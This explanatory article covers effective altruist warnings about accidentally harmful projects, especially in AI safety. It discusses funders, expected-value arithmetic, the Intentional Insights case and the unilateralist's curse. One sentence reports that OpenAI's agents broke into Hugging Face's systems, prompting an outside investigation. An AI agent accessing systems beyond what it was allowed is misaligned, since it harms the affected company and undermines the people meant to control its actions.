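# Downside-Risk Warnings in Effective Altruist Career Advice and Project Funding

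## Effective altruism, its advisers and its funders

Effective altruism (EA) is a movement of people who try to find out what helps others most and then do it. It developed in Oxford and a few other places from about 2010, and has its own career advisers, grantmaking funds, conferences and online forum. Since about 2018, the advisers and funders have warned newcomers that a well-intentioned project can accidentally do great harm, especially in a young field. They most often have in mind AI safety, the effort to keep advanced artificial intelligence from causing a catastrophe. Critics, many of them inside the movement, reply that the warnings discourage useful people and leave a handful of funders to decide which projects go ahead.

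Suppose a software engineer with a first-year budget and two friends ready to join her wants to start a small group to brief legislative staff on the dangers of advanced AI. A career adviser tells her that AI policy is about the easiest area in which to make things worse without noticing, and suggests she first spend a few years at an established organization. She applies to a fund anyway. It rejects her application, and she hears secondhand that someone who read it thought the project might do harm.

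In a 2023 Facebook thread, *Discussion about AI Safety funding (FB transcript)*, Kat Woods of the organization Nonlinear said she often talked to dejected people whom funders had rejected. She wanted to tell them that evaluation is noisy and that one rejection proves little. Claire Zabel, a program officer at Open Philanthropy, effective altruism's largest funder, agreed that evaluation is noisy. But she said that a substantial fraction of the rejected applications she had seen for work on the long-term future (though "very far from all") seemed harmful in expectation, not just poor value for money.

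If the person who read the engineer's application was right, the refusal spared a young field a blunder, but if not, it prevented a useful organization from being founded, and the engineer may not try again. The people who issued such warnings knew about this risk. In *Ways people trying to do good accidentally make things worse*, the best-known statement of the case, the career advisers at 80,000 Hours listed discouraging "high-value projects" among their biggest concerns about their own article. They also expected cautious people, who least need the advice, to take it most to heart.

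### Who advises and who pays

80,000 Hours is named after the approximate number of hours in a working life. It publishes career guides and a podcast and advises people one to one, steering them toward problems it considers important and neglected. Because it gives advice rather than grants, it cannot stop anyone from working on a problem, but it influences newcomers through what they read before deciding whether to try.

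The Centre for Effective Altruism runs the EA Global conferences and supports the EA Forum, a community blog and discussion site. According to the EA Forum's *Effective Altruism Forum*, the site opened in 2014, and a dedicated team relaunched it on new code in 2018. Much of the dispute over downside warnings took place there, in posts and comments.

EA Funds pools money from many donors and lets small committees decide where it goes. One of its funds, the Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF), supports work on AI and other long-term risks, and it is often the first place a person without an institution applies. Its grants can be small, and those in the Long-Term Future Fund's *August 2019* (2019) report include $10,000 for a note-taking program, $23,000 for one person to spend a year building technical skills for AI safety, and $60,000 to place a staff member in government. ARM Fund's *Our grantmaking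 process*, written by a team that had worked under the LTFF, says the LTFF was also the first to pay for Robert Miles's videos explaining AI safety, when other funders doubted the value of public communication outside papers and dense blog posts.

Coefficient Giving, called Open Philanthropy until November 2025, works on a much larger scale. Most of its money has come from Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. Formally, Coefficient Giving only recommends grants, but a commenter in *lukeprog's quick takes*, replying to one of its grantmakers, who posts as lukeprog, recalled that Good Ventures almost never rejected its recommendations. Stan (2026), in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, reported that a single $36 million grant from Coefficient Giving sustains Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how to keep AI systems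 under control. That grant is about 1,500 times the $23,000 the LTFF gave for a year of study. AI accounts for a minority of Coefficient Giving's funding, and global health and development has received far more.

The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) is between the two in size. Most of its money comes from Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype. Because Tallinn also invests in AI companies, he appoints other people to choose the grants. SFF's giving rose from $16 million in 2022 to $41 million in 2024.

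### Expected value, counterfactual impact and downside risk

Effective altruist advisers and funders reason with three ideas, which the engineer's project can illustrate. The first is expected value, the sum of each possible outcome's value multiplied by its probability. Suppose her group has a small chance of lasting success, a small chance of doing damage (for instance, by giving legislators a poor first impression of everyone who works on the problem), and a large chance of achieving nothing. The values below are in arbitrary units and compare each outcome with a world in which nobody starts such a group.

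| Outcome | Probability | Value | Probability × value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lasting success | 10% | +100 | +10 |
| Failure | 80% | 0 | 0 |
| Harm | 10% | −60 | −6 |
| Expected value | | | +4 |

On these numbers, the project is worth starting, even though it will probably fail. The 10% in the third row is its downside risk, the chance that it leaves the world worse off than if nobody had tried.

A more pessimistic grantmaker might put the chance of harm at 20% and the chance of plain failure at 70%. The expected value then drops to 10 − 12 = −2, so the project should be refused even though the hoped-for success is the same. The break-even point is a harm probability of about 17%. Nobody can measure whether a new policy group has a 10% or a 20% chance of doing damage, so two careful people can reach opposite verdicts without either making an arithmetic mistake. Much of the later quarrel is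 about who gets to supply the number in the third row and how far anyone should trust it.

Counterfactual impact is the difference between what happens with a project and what would have happened without it. The table is based on the assumption that there would be no group without the engineer. But if a more experienced team was planning the same work for next year, with an expected value of +6, and drops the plan on hearing that she is already doing it, her counterfactual impact is 4 − 6 = −2, even though her group is still worth +4 taken alone. 80,000 Hours gives the example of a first-year medical student who takes charge of an injured pedestrian, so that a passerby who was about to call an ambulance does not. The student visibly helps, but the patient ends up with worse care. This kind of harm is hard to detect because nobody sees the care the patient would otherwise have received.

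(The same subtraction applies to the warning. Talking the engineer out of her plan prevents harm only if she would otherwise have found the money and gone ahead.)

Failure and harm differ in who bears the loss and whether it has a limit, though they are easy to confuse because funders refuse projects on both grounds. A failed project loses roughly what its founders and backers put into it. In 80,000 Hours' example, the writer of an unpublished novel has lost some time. A harmful project can hurt people who never agreed to the risk, and the loss can be many times the project's budget. EA Forum's *Accidental harm* defines the term as harm from the unforeseen effects of attempts to do good. 80,000 Hours lists six ways it can happen, from poor judgment to crowding others out.

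Failure and harm are hard to separate in one of the six routes to harm that 80,000 Hours lists, where a failed project takes money and staff that could have gone to a better one. Read strictly, this would make almost any failure harmful, because money nearly always has a better use. For the warning to mean more than "spend wisely", it has to refer to losses beyond the resources themselves, such as a damaged reputation or a leaked secret.

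These warnings are not advice against starting projects, and the people who gave the early ones said so. In a talk at EA Global in October 2018, Dalton and Vollmer said that listeners easily simplify the subject to "doing projects is good" or "doing projects is bad". They said the truth was somewhere in between, and that the risks apply as much to existing organizations as to new ones.

### Why AI safety is the central case

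80,000 Hours considers some causes riskier than others. It regards global health as relatively safe because the area is enormous, almost everyone accepts it as legitimate, and success is often measurable. It says that policy and strategy for transformative AI, meaning AI powerful enough to reshape society, "might be the very riskiest that we recommend". Its reasons are that people dispute whether the problem is real, the field's reputation is not yet settled, success is hard to measure, and much of the work is getting groups with conflicting interests to coordinate. It calls areas like this "fragile fields".

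The field's small size made each of these risks worse. One conspicuous blunder could plausibly affect what outsiders thought of everyone else in it. When Tom McGrath and five co-organizers wrote the proposal *AI Safety Research Camp* at the start of 2018, they planned for about twenty participants in teams of three to five and designed the whole event around a shortage of experts. Advisers would give one or two sessions of several hours to help choose the projects, then comment on drafts at the end, because informal enquiries suggested that a longer commitment would be hard to get. The organizers hoped that within a year three or more participants would have funding or a research job.

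But 80,000 Hours itself starts from the observation that one person can do the most good on neglected problems, and that the same leverage magnifies mistakes. A small field therefore raises the stakes in both the first and third rows of the table, but its size does not show which are larger.

Funding was as concentrated as expertise. *Timeline of AI safety* names Peter Thiel and Jaan Tallinn as key funders from 2000 to 2012. By 2022 there was far more money, but few people decided how to spend it. The forum post *Issues with centralised grantmaking*, published that year, estimated that about a dozen people gave out hundreds of millions of dollars across all of the movement's causes. In a 2023 Facebook thread, Thomas Larsen, a grant evaluator at EA Funds, guessed that spending was $100 million to $200 million a year and thought $1 billion would be reasonable. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026)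 reported that wealthy tech donors had spent hundreds of millions over the past decade on nonprofits and grants urging elite institutions to take the danger seriously. These figures are loose, differ in scope and are not audited totals, but they all indicate that a small number of donors provided large sums. An engineer turned down by one funder had far fewer others to try than a novelist turned down by one publisher, and the funders often knew one another.

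The field's standing has since risen. Stan reported that when OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, OpenAI brought in Redwood Research as one of two outside investigators. 80,000 Hours was writing in an earlier period when it described the field as disputed, and some of the reasons it gave for special caution have weakened.

### Chronology, 2016–2026

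- 2016: Open Philanthropy makes the potential risks of advanced AI a high priority. Its reasoning, in Coefficient Giving's *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, is that the problem is extremely important and highly neglected.
- April 2018: The first AI Safety Camp meets on Gran Canaria.
- October 2018: 80,000 Hours publishes its article on accidental harm, by Robert Wiblin and Howie Lempel, on the 16th. The announcement, 80,000 Hours' *New article*, calls the topic "admittedly demotivating". Max Dalton and Jonas Vollmer give their EA Global talk on the 27th.
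- March 2019: EA person (2019), in *EA is vetting-constrained*, attributes the lack of new organizations to a bottleneck in evaluating them.
- December 2019: Samuel Hilton posts "Managing risk in the EA policy space" on the EA Forum.
- 2020: Michael Aird writes on information hazards and downside risks. Daniel Kokotajlo and Alexandra Oprea publish "Counterproductive altruism" in the journal *Philosophical Perspectives*.
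- 2022: The FTX Future Fund, which draws its money from the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, holds its first open funding round. A memo against "mass movement building" in AI safety circulates, as the later essay *AI safety undervalues founders* recalls. FTX collapses in November, and in December prosecutors charge its chief executive, Sam Bankman-Fried, with fraud.
- 2023: Nonlinear opens a network through which more than 50 funders can read the same application. On September 21 Marius Hobbhahn, who had recently started Apollo Research, publishes *There should be more AI safety orgs*.
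- 2025: An organizer of the research training program MATS publishes *AI safety undervalues founders*. The campaign group ControlAI pays YouTube creators to cover AI risk, and one collaboration draws 1.6 million views. In November Open Philanthropy becomes Coefficient Giving.
- September 2026: Alexander Berger, chief executive of Coefficient Giving, projects that AI wealth will add roughly $40 billion a year to American philanthropy as a whole if Anthropic and OpenAI list their shares.

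## Ways of doing harm by accident: what the career advice says

Robert Wiblin and Howie Lempel wrote the 80,000 Hours article on accidental harm in October 2018, and the organization has since revised it. 80,000 Hours advises people to choose neglected and important problems and to increase their influence over them, and each part of this advice makes mistakes more harmful. Setting back work on an important problem is worse than setting back work on a trivial one, and an influential person's errors affect more people.

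The article describes six ways of doing harm by accident, from the most obvious to the least. It leaves out bad luck, where someone made the best decision available and things went wrong anyway, and cases where people succeed at something that turns out to be harmful in itself.

### Six routes to harm

The most obvious way to do harm by accident is to make a mistake that a more competent person would have foreseen. The usual example is Scared Straight, a program meant to reduce crime that researchers found had increased it. People new to work on extinction risks can go wrong more subtly. Someone who learns that a technology could be used as a weapon may want to pressure politicians to act by alerting the public, but may end up alerting people who would use it as one. This is an example of an information hazard, where true information does harm by spreading.

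The article also counts quarrels as a way of doing harm, because they destroy trust and put off recruits. Its example is Ignaz Semmelweis, who realized in 1847 that doctors could save patients by washing their hands. Infections on his unit plummeted, but he fell out with the hospital, which demoted him, and doctors abandoned the practice for decades. The article suggests that the establishment might have accepted handwashing much sooner if he had communicated better. But the example fits badly with the article's own counterfactual definition of harm. Without Semmelweis, the patients on his unit would have had no handwashing at all, so he did harm in that sense only if his quarrels delayed an idea that someone more tactful would soon have had. The established experts, whom the article elsewhere advises newcomers to consult, were also wrong about handwashing.

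Reputational harm happens because outsiders judge a field by its most visible members. The most striking example 80,000 Hours gives is the collapse of FTX, whose chief executive, Sam Bankman-Fried, had said he was practicing effective altruism by "earning to give", or taking a well-paid job to donate the income. His disgrace also damaged the reputation of the movement and the areas he claimed to support. The case is weaker evidence of the risk from newcomers, because Bankman-Fried ran a large and famous company, and 80,000 Hours notes that a low-profile project is unlikely to attract much attention if it fails.

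Small projects can do less obvious harm. A founder might pitch a half-thought-out idea to every millionaire who might like it. They turn her down and are then less willing to meet anyone with a similar plan. Visible but mediocre work can also hurt a field, because people judge the field by its typical output. Similarly, a CV with five papers in top journals is more impressive than one with the same five and ten unpublishable ones. A weak paper may also be the first thing a promising graduate student reads on the subject. But perfectionism can be a mistake too, according to the career advice, and anyone in doubt can share work privately first.

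Even a well-run project that does some good can leave the world worse off through resource diversion, if its money, staff and attention would have done more good elsewhere. Founders should therefore compare their results with those of another project that could plausibly have used the money. People who work on international development often use GiveDirectly, a charity that gives cash to poor people, as the baseline.

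Early choices can also be hard to undo. When 80,000 Hours was new, it promoted earning to give, which it thought was a good option but not necessarily the best, because the idea brought easy publicity. Despite several later statements that most people should not do it, many people still believe it is the organization's top recommendation. Most people give a new group only a moment's attention, journalists draw on what earlier journalists wrote, and a group attracts supporters who agree with whatever it said first. (This was the same idea that Bankman-Fried later invoked, so the early publicity may have cost the movement more than the article allows.)

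Crowding out happens when one group's announcement discourages others from trying the same thing. The organization believes its own plan to research high-impact careers made others in the movement slower to start a similar project. Crowding out is most avoidable when someone announces a project but never gets it going. Several people told the authors they had decided not to start a local effective altruism group because one already existed, but the existing group then became inactive.

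The last way to do harm by accident is to create other coordination problems. People already in a field have to spend time coordinating with each new person or group, and trust is harder to maintain among people who do not know one another. Someone who joins a small field may do useful work and still take up more of the others' time than the work is worth.

Many of the first-hand examples are about 80,000 Hours itself. Besides promoting earning to give and crowding out others, it hired too quickly and marketed itself before it had a product people wanted. By its own account, most of these beginner's errors only slowed it down. Its survival after several of the listed mistakes is some evidence against reading the list as a reason not to start.

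### Fragile fields

The authors expect these risks to be concentrated in fields where one or more of six conditions hold:

- The field has no settled reputation or direction.
- Feedback is poor, so people cannot tell whether they are succeeding.
- Experts do not agree, the problem is hard to measure, and outsiders judge it by the people involved.
- Opponents could use one group's mistakes to make the whole field look bad.
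- Uncovering or spreading sensitive information can do harm.
- Things are already going unexpectedly well, so a random shock is more likely to hurt than to help.

AI policy and strategy meets several of these conditions, which is why 80,000 Hours ranks it as perhaps the riskiest area it recommends. Some of the conditions increase both the potential harm and the potential benefit. For example, first impressions have an unusually large effect, good or bad, in a field with no settled reputation. Hostile opponents and dangerous secrets, however, only add ways for a project to go wrong.

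According to the article, the potential for harm in such fields can match or exceed the potential for good. *Counterproductive altruism* (2020), by Daniel Kokotajlo and Alexandra Oprea, makes a more general argument. Effective altruists often say that a few interventions do vastly more good than the rest, and they support this with extreme examples, observational studies and an argument from inefficient markets. Kokotajlo and Oprea replied that the same arguments also support the existence of a few vastly harmful interventions. The most good an altruist can do might then be to stop someone, herself included, from launching one. Even if they are right about how bad the worst projects can be, a funder would still need to know how common they are and how to recognize them in advance.

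The simplest precaution in the article is to drop any option that might have a big negative effect and choose the best of the rest. But according to the article, the options with the most upside often have the biggest downside too, so this rule could eliminate everything worth doing. The fallback is to match caution to the stakes. Someone running a few university events needs little vetting (a check on the project and its people), while someone advocating a major change in government policy needs a lot. The engineer who wants to brief legislative staff is closer to the second case, though her first few meetings are much smaller in scale than a national campaign.

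### What the 2018 talk added

Max Dalton and Jonas Vollmer made many of the same points eleven days after the article appeared, in their talk at EA Global (2018). They also described an "attention hazard", a project whose mistakes take up the time of senior people elsewhere. Vollmer thought this could be particularly harmful because the movement seemed to be short of managers.

They also added "drift". For example, if several people use economic models to choose between strategies, modeling may become fashionable and draw in more economists. Dalton described a more worrying version, in which someone in 2018 runs a project on the edge of what seems sensible, someone in 2019 takes it as a reference point and does something slightly less sensible, and after enough years the community is working on projects that achieve very little. Vollmer added that drift can be an improvement if the unusual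 project has discovered something important.

The speakers also worried about messages that lose their qualifications as people repeat them. Dalton thought people had shortened the early career advice to "everyone should earn to give" and were now simplifying it the other way, to "no one should".

Unlike the article, the talk also lists good side effects. Founders learn skills and find out which strategies work. Dalton thought this information especially valuable because it is easy to share and many people can use it. A successful charity makes people think better of effective giving. Being early can also help. If the first person to talk publicly about safe AI does it well, and the next person would have done it badly, the first has improved the whole later debate.

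These benefits raise the expected value of the engineer's project, where plain failure counted as zero. If a failed group still trains its founders and teaches others what not to try, and this is worth +2, then an 80% chance of plain failure raises the expected value from +4 to +5.6. The probability of harm at which the project stops being worthwhile rises from about 17% to about 19%. The change is small, but it makes the project easier to justify, and anyone who counts only the hidden harms will miss it.

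The talk and the article differ in emphasis when they discuss reputational risk. Vollmer thought this risk was particularly important for small projects, because the public may take one of them to represent all of effective altruism. 80,000 Hours stresses that bigger, higher-profile failures do more damage. A small project may well do harm out of proportion to its budget, as Vollmer feared, but only if it attracts attention, which most small projects don't.

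### What diversion and crowding out rule out

Like resource diversion, crowding out could count against almost any project, since any announcement might deter someone else. Neither can rule out a particular project without some further condition.

80,000 Hours says the risk of diversion is larger when the founder is an unusually good salesperson or exaggerates the project's impact, when donors and employees cannot tell which projects are best, or when the resources would have been used well without her. At EA Global, Dalton said that people whom a founder asks for money or work also consider whether the project is a good idea, which gives her a "sanity check". He liked the norm that projects should just try to fundraise and hire. Vollmer generally agreed, except where the founder is so charismatic that people support her when they shouldn't.

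Diversion is therefore mostly a problem of bad choices by donors and employees, who may be misinformed or charmed. If the engineer describes her plan honestly to a fund that compares it with other applications, the fund can judge better than she can whether the money has a better use. The risk of diversion then gives her little reason not to apply, though it is a strong reason not to oversell the plan. The risk is smaller still if she brings in donors who would otherwise have given nothing to the cause.

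The harm from crowding out depends on whether a better team would otherwise have come along. In the earlier example, the engineer's group was worth +4 and a more experienced team's would have been worth +6. Let *q* be the probability that this team would have gone ahead without her but drops out because of her. Her counterfactual impact is then 4 − 6*q*, which is negative only if *q* is above two-thirds. If she announces a group and never starts it, her impact is −6*q*, which is negative for any *q* above zero. So she has good reason to ask around before announcing anything, and to be honest with herself about whether she will follow through. She has much less reason to stay out of a field where few others are likely to try. According to the career advice, it is also bad when qualified people see a gap and leave it because they assume someone else is handling it.

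Crowding out and the added burden of coordination also partly offset each other. If the engineer's group replaces another team, the field has no more groups to coordinate than it would have had without hers. If her group replaces nobody, it makes coordination harder but crowds nobody out. A critic who counts both harms in full against her project is counting some of the harm twice.

### Regression to the mean

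Dalton told his audience that a couple of days earlier he had seen no general reason for hidden side effects to be bad more often than good, but conversations at the conference had changed his mind. One argument that persuaded him was the unilateralist's curse, in which the most optimistic of several people ends up deciding for all of them. Another was regression to the mean. Effective altruism seemed to be doing unusually well for a social movement, so a random change was more likely to pull it down toward the average than push it up. The last of the six conditions for a fragile field is a one-line version of this argument.

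When results depend partly on luck, unusually good ones tend to be followed by more average ones, which is called regression to the mean. A student who comes top in one exam will probably do a little worse in the next, whatever anyone does in between. Likewise, a movement that has been lucky can expect to do less well later, but that does not mean new projects caused the decline.

Blaming the projects requires assuming that each one makes the movement a little more like an average movement. Suppose the movement's quality is 10, an average movement's is 4, and a small project replaces 1% of what is distinctive about the movement with something average. The loss is 1% of the difference of 6, or 0.06, and the project does net harm only if its intended benefit is smaller than that. A very large project might replace 20%, for a loss of 1.2.

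The argument is a reason to discount the benefits of new projects, especially large ones, but does not show that they do harm on average. People do not choose projects at random, and Dalton began the talk by saying that effective altruists pick projects because the visible effects are positive. The argument also depends on the movement being above average. If the FTX scandal pushed its standing below average, the same reasoning would imply that random shocks now tend to help, which few people would treat as a reason to found an organization.

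80,000 Hours applies the idea more soundly to someone who ranks several plans and picks the top one. She has probably overestimated that plan, so it tends to be closer to average than it looks. The engineer should then shrink her estimate of +4 toward the average of the plans she might have chosen. The estimate would become negative only if the average plan was harmful.

### Intentional Insights

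Dalton's example of an attention hazard was Intentional Insights, which Gleb Tsipursky and his wife started in January 2014 to promote rational thinking, according to Tsipursky's *Intentional Insights and the Effective Altruism Movement*. The group also marketed effective altruism to the public. *Concerns with Intentional Insights*, which Kaufman, Lewis and three colleagues published in October 2016, documented the group's conduct at length. One of those colleagues was Claire Zabel, the Open Philanthropy program officer.

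The group listed other organizations as active collaborators after only minor contact with them. Giving What We Can, which runs a pledge to donate to charity, asked the group in May 2016 to stop claiming its support, but the group's documents still named it in mid-October. Contractors praised Tsipursky's posts on the group's blog, the EA Forum and the discussion site LessWrong without disclosing that he paid them, and he thanked them as if they were strangers. He required contractors to volunteer at least two hours for every paid hour, which cut a $3 hourly wage to $1. The group claimed that its articles for a partner charity regularly reached more than 5,000 people, at least 12% of whom donated. The charity estimated that all the articles together brought about 3,000 visitors and two or three donations.

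Kaufman and colleagues also rejected some accusations against Tsipursky, including that he had paid directly for fake Facebook likes. They credited him with getting articles about effective altruism into *Time* and the Huffington Post.

The Centre for Effective Altruism then cut its ties with the group. Writing for the Centre in *Setting Community Norms and Values*, MacAskill (2016) found it most remarkable that Tsipursky had changed so little after many people told him his plans were actively harmful. The Centre had considered banning him from the EA Forum for three months, but MacAskill felt it lacked the legitimacy to do so. He proposed a set of guiding principles and a community panel to assess serious violations. One commenter objected that most people who do harm through incompetence stop when someone speaks to them privately, and that public shaming would drive them and their friends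 out of the movement.

MacAskill estimated that community members spend hundreds of hours documenting such behavior. A commenter on the open letter made a similar estimate for this case and counted about 100,000 words of discussion. Some commenters called this a huge waste. Others thought such a thorough and fair investigation would make people more careful about honesty in future.

The argument resumed in April 2019, when *How x-risk projects are different from startups* (Kulveit, 2019) argued that projects to reduce existential risk can do harm many orders of magnitude larger than their own size. Halffull, a commenter, asked for examples, and Vollmer named Intentional Insights as the best-known example. Halffull answered that the community had recognized the problem and handled it well, with "almost no damage". Vollmer replied that the open letter alone had probably taken several weeks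 of senior staff time, on top of internal discussions at several organizations.

Vollmer and Halffull hardly disagreed about the facts, though Vollmer did not point to any lasting damage and Halffull did not count the hours. A few hundred hours of senior people's time is a real but limited loss, and the number of hours depended partly on how thorough the critics chose to be. The case is also a poor guide to the risk from someone like the engineer. Most of what Kaufman and colleagues documented was misleading conduct that people in any field would object to. Tsipursky had carried on after repeated complaints, so an article about accidental harm would probably not have stopped him.

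People who may know of better examples have been reluctant to name them. Kulveit said he could probably list about ten projects or actions with large downsides, but expected that doing so would cause controversy and not help much. He offered hypothetical cases, such as persuading an international regulator to certify AI systems as safe before anyone has done the basic research. Vollmer also preferred not to criticize well-intentioned projects in public. This was considerate toward the founders, but it left outsiders to judge the danger mainly from two scandals, a minor one and a later, very large one.

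### The authors' worry about their own advice

80,000 Hours' October 2018 announcement already included the remark that cautious people need the advice least and heed it most, and the wording has barely changed since. The remark describes a serious problem with any general warning, as an invented example shows. Suppose 100 people are each thinking of starting a project. Half are careful, with a 5% chance of doing harm, and half are reckless, with a 25% chance. Without a warning, the expected number of harmful projects is 15. If a warning deters 20 of the careful people and 5 of the reckless ones, that number falls to 12.75, but the expected share of projects that do harm rises from 15% to 17%, because most of the people who dropped out were careful.

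Whether that trade is worthwhile depends on what the lost projects would have achieved. Suppose each had a 10% chance of a success worth 100 units, and each harmful project does 60 units of harm, as in the engineer's case. The warning then prevents 135 units of harm and loses 250 units of benefit. If it deterred mainly reckless people, it could easily prevent more harm than it loses in benefit. The article cannot settle the empirical question of how many readers the warning put off, and which ones.

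Dalton and Vollmer tried to correct for this at EA Global. They said listeners should probably go ahead if they thought they were unusually likely to coordinate well and notice such harms. Dalton's "slightly glib version" was that being in the room was a good sign. But overconfident people also think they coordinate well, so this advice is reliable only if listeners judge themselves accurately.

Surviving fragments of older versions suggest that the article has become more cautionary in some ways and less so in others. The 2018 opening emphasized important and neglected problems, while the current one adds influence as a third source of danger and warns that even people who are trying to be cautious can make things much worse. The FTX example must date from December 2022 or later. But the current introduction also tells readers that having a significant impact means taking some bets against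 conventional wisdom. An undated excerpt on Giving Compass, a site for donors, gives stricter advice on gaining experience. It says that in particularly complicated areas, it might take "five years or more" before someone should lead a project, while the current text says only that it "can take longer".

The ending has also changed. An earlier version said that most projects that had gone ahead in the movement had positive expected value, and that new projects typically made the authors excited rather than wary. The current conclusion omits that judgment and says that few people even try to solve the world's most pressing problems, that no project is perfect, and that readers "can probably help".

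## The unilateralist's curse and the rule of consulting others first

*The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) gave the standard account of the curse, and 80,000 Hours repeats its opening example. Scientists working on an HIV vaccine accidentally create an airborne strain of the virus. Publishing the discovery could help others build defenses, but it could also help someone build a weapon. Most of the team think publication is too risky. One disagrees and mentions the discovery at a conference, and soon the details are widely known.

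The name comes from the "winner's curse" in auctions. Even if bidders are right on average about what an item is worth, the highest bidder has probably overestimated it and so overpays. Something similar happened in Australia in the 1850s, when many people could have introduced rabbits to the wild. Thomas Austin, a wealthy grazier, did so in 1859, reportedly saying that a few could do little harm, and rabbits went on to destroy large areas of farmland.

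### The argument and its premises

The argument has four premises:

- Everyone involved wants the common good. They disagree only about whether the step would serve it, so the bad result does not depend on anyone being selfish.
- Each person's estimate of the step's value is the true value plus a random error. The errors are independent, and too high as often as too low.
- Any one person can take the step without help, and its value is the same whoever takes it.
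- Nobody can undo it.

If a step's true value is negative, each additional person who could take it raises the chance that someone will mistakenly judge it to be good. Even if the estimates are accurate on average, the highest one tends to be too high, and more so in a larger group. So when each member of a group acts on their own best judgment, which is sensible for a person alone, the group takes too many harmful actions.

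The fourth premise is not strictly necessary. Bostrom and colleagues said that the problem is worse when the step is irreversible, but that a milder form remains even when the step can be reversed, because people waste effort reversing mistakes and some harm may happen before anyone notices.

Suppose the errors follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, so that about two estimates in three fall within 1 of the truth. (The unit here is the size of a typical error, not the unit used in the engineer's table.) Let the true value of a project be −1. One person judging alone will think it worthwhile only if her error is greater than +1, which happens 16% of the time. If five people judge independently, the chance that all five hold back is 0.84 to the fifth power, or 42%, so somebody goes ahead 58% of the time. With ten people, that rises to 82%, even though each person's chance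 of going ahead is still 16%.

A majority vote almost removes the problem. A group of five would approve the same project only if at least three members made an error greater than +1, which happens 3% of the time.

### How to lift the curse

Bostrom and colleagues proposed a "principle of conformity", under which people in this position should reduce their likelihood of acting alone by just enough to cancel the group's bias. They described three ways to follow it.

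The most obvious remedy for the unilateralist's curse is to share information and reasoning before anyone acts. But talking takes time, the people who could act may not know of one another, and sometimes the information is itself dangerous to share. People also often still disagree after hearing all the same facts.

Someone who cannot consult the others can still discount her own estimate. Her decision matters only if nobody else goes ahead, so she should ask what the project is probably worth given that everyone else has looked at it and declined. Sensible bidders at auctions do the same when they bid less than their estimate of an item's value. In the paper's example, where the true values of possible projects are spread around zero with a standard deviation of 1, two people should each act only on an estimate above 0.54, and four people only on an estimate above 1. With four people, the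 higher threshold cuts the chance that somebody launches the project worth −1 from about 50% to 9%, while a project worth +1 still goes ahead 94% of the time.

People can also defer to the group in their actions while keeping their own opinions, or "comply in action, defy in thought". Almost any rule for choosing who decides would remove the bias. Even letting the tallest person decide would do so, since height has nothing to do with optimism, though that person might have poor judgment and few groups would accept the rule. More practical options are to follow existing laws and customs, hold a majority vote, or imagine how such a vote would go. In 1974 a large group of American microbiologists agreed to stop research on recombinant DNA until they could discuss its safety. They kept to the moratorium until the Asilomar conference of February 1975, which produced guidelines for resuming the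 work.

The forum post *Rational unilateralists aren't so cursed* examines discounting more closely. It points out that the curse affects only people who act naively on their own impression, and uses a 1998 result about juries to work out what fully rational people would do. Suppose 15 people each have an impression that is right 75% of the time, and publishing a paper is as likely to be good as bad. Each person who likes the idea should then publish with a probability of only about 15%. By the post's formulas, a harmful paper is then published 43% of the time, compared with 99% if everyone acts naively, but a good paper stays unpublished 18% of the time. A majority vote gets either case wrong less than 2% of the time. Private caution is therefore a poor substitute for consulting others, which the engineer can do.

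### The same arithmetic in reverse

If everyone has to agree before a project can start, the most pessimistic person decides. Bostrom and colleagues called this case formally equivalent to the unilateralist's curse, with the sign reversed. One of their examples is the United Nations Security Council, where any of the five permanent members can veto a resolution. Another is a Norse myth in which the god Baldr could leave the underworld only if everything in the world wept for him, and one giantess refused.

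Suppose a project has a true value of +1 and all ten people must approve it. Each has a 16% chance of wrongly thinking it harmful, so at least one blocks it 82% of the time. If three objections are needed to block it, the group does so about 20% of the time.

| Rule | Harmful project (−1) goes ahead | Good project (+1) does not |
|---|---|---|
| One person decides | 16% | 16% |
| Any one of five can act | 58% | under 0.1% |
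| Any one of ten can act | 82% | under 0.1% |
| Majority of five | 3% | 3% |
| All ten must approve | under 0.1% | 82% |
| Three objectors out of ten can stop it | under 0.1% | 20% |

MacAskill (2022), in *Effective altruism and the current funding situation*, called this the "bureaucrat's curse", a phrase he credited to Nick Beckstead. He thought effective altruists were generally too cautious. When one person strongly objects to a plan, he wrote, going ahead feels irresponsible even when it would be right. He had also seen people use the unilateralist's curse to argue against competition, as if every organization in the movement should have a monopoly. He thought the right guide was the median opinion, not the most optimistic or most pessimistic one.

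MacAskill added that the harmful projects he had heard about mostly came from people who did not care what others thought. He said this in May 2022, six months before FTX collapsed, when he also believed the community was managing the risk of harm "pretty well". He may still have been right about how cautious people were, but this is one well-connected person's impression.

### Whether people are already too conformist

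Bostrom and colleagues raised an awkward objection to their own principle. Much of what people now regard as progress came from mavericks whose contemporaries disapproved of them. For example, Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, which revealed how badly the Vietnam War was going, although most of the officials who could have leaked them presumably thought doing so was wrong. If he had deferred to an imagined vote among those officials, he would have kept quiet.

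They answered that successful mavericks may simply be more memorable than failed ones, and that Ellsberg might have won a vote that included the public. They also allowed that the curse may have done some good in the past by offsetting excessive deference to authority, so whether to lift it depends on whether people are still too deferential.

The forum post *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* defends acting alone and lists the pressures that already discourage it, including loyalty, the wish to fit in, lost funding and missed promotions. One of its heroes is Semmelweis, whom 80,000 Hours uses as a warning about poor communication.

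Suppose that, in the model, five people all underestimate projects by 1, on top of their random errors. If any of them can act alone, the good project goes ahead 97% of the time and the harmful one 11% of the time. If they take a majority vote instead, the harmful project almost never goes ahead, but the good one goes ahead only half the time, because voting cancels random errors but not shared ones. So the case for consulting others is weaker in a community that is already timid, and people disagree about whether effective altruism is one.

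### The practical rules in the career advice

Based on this argument, 80,000 Hours advises people with a plan to run it past informed people in the field and try to reach a shared view of its value. If a significant minority still expects the plan to do significant harm, they should drop it. They should treat the objection that a plan won't achieve much quite differently from the objection that it will do damage. 80,000 Hours also says they should usually work in an area for at least one to three years before taking on higher-stakes projects or leading one independently.

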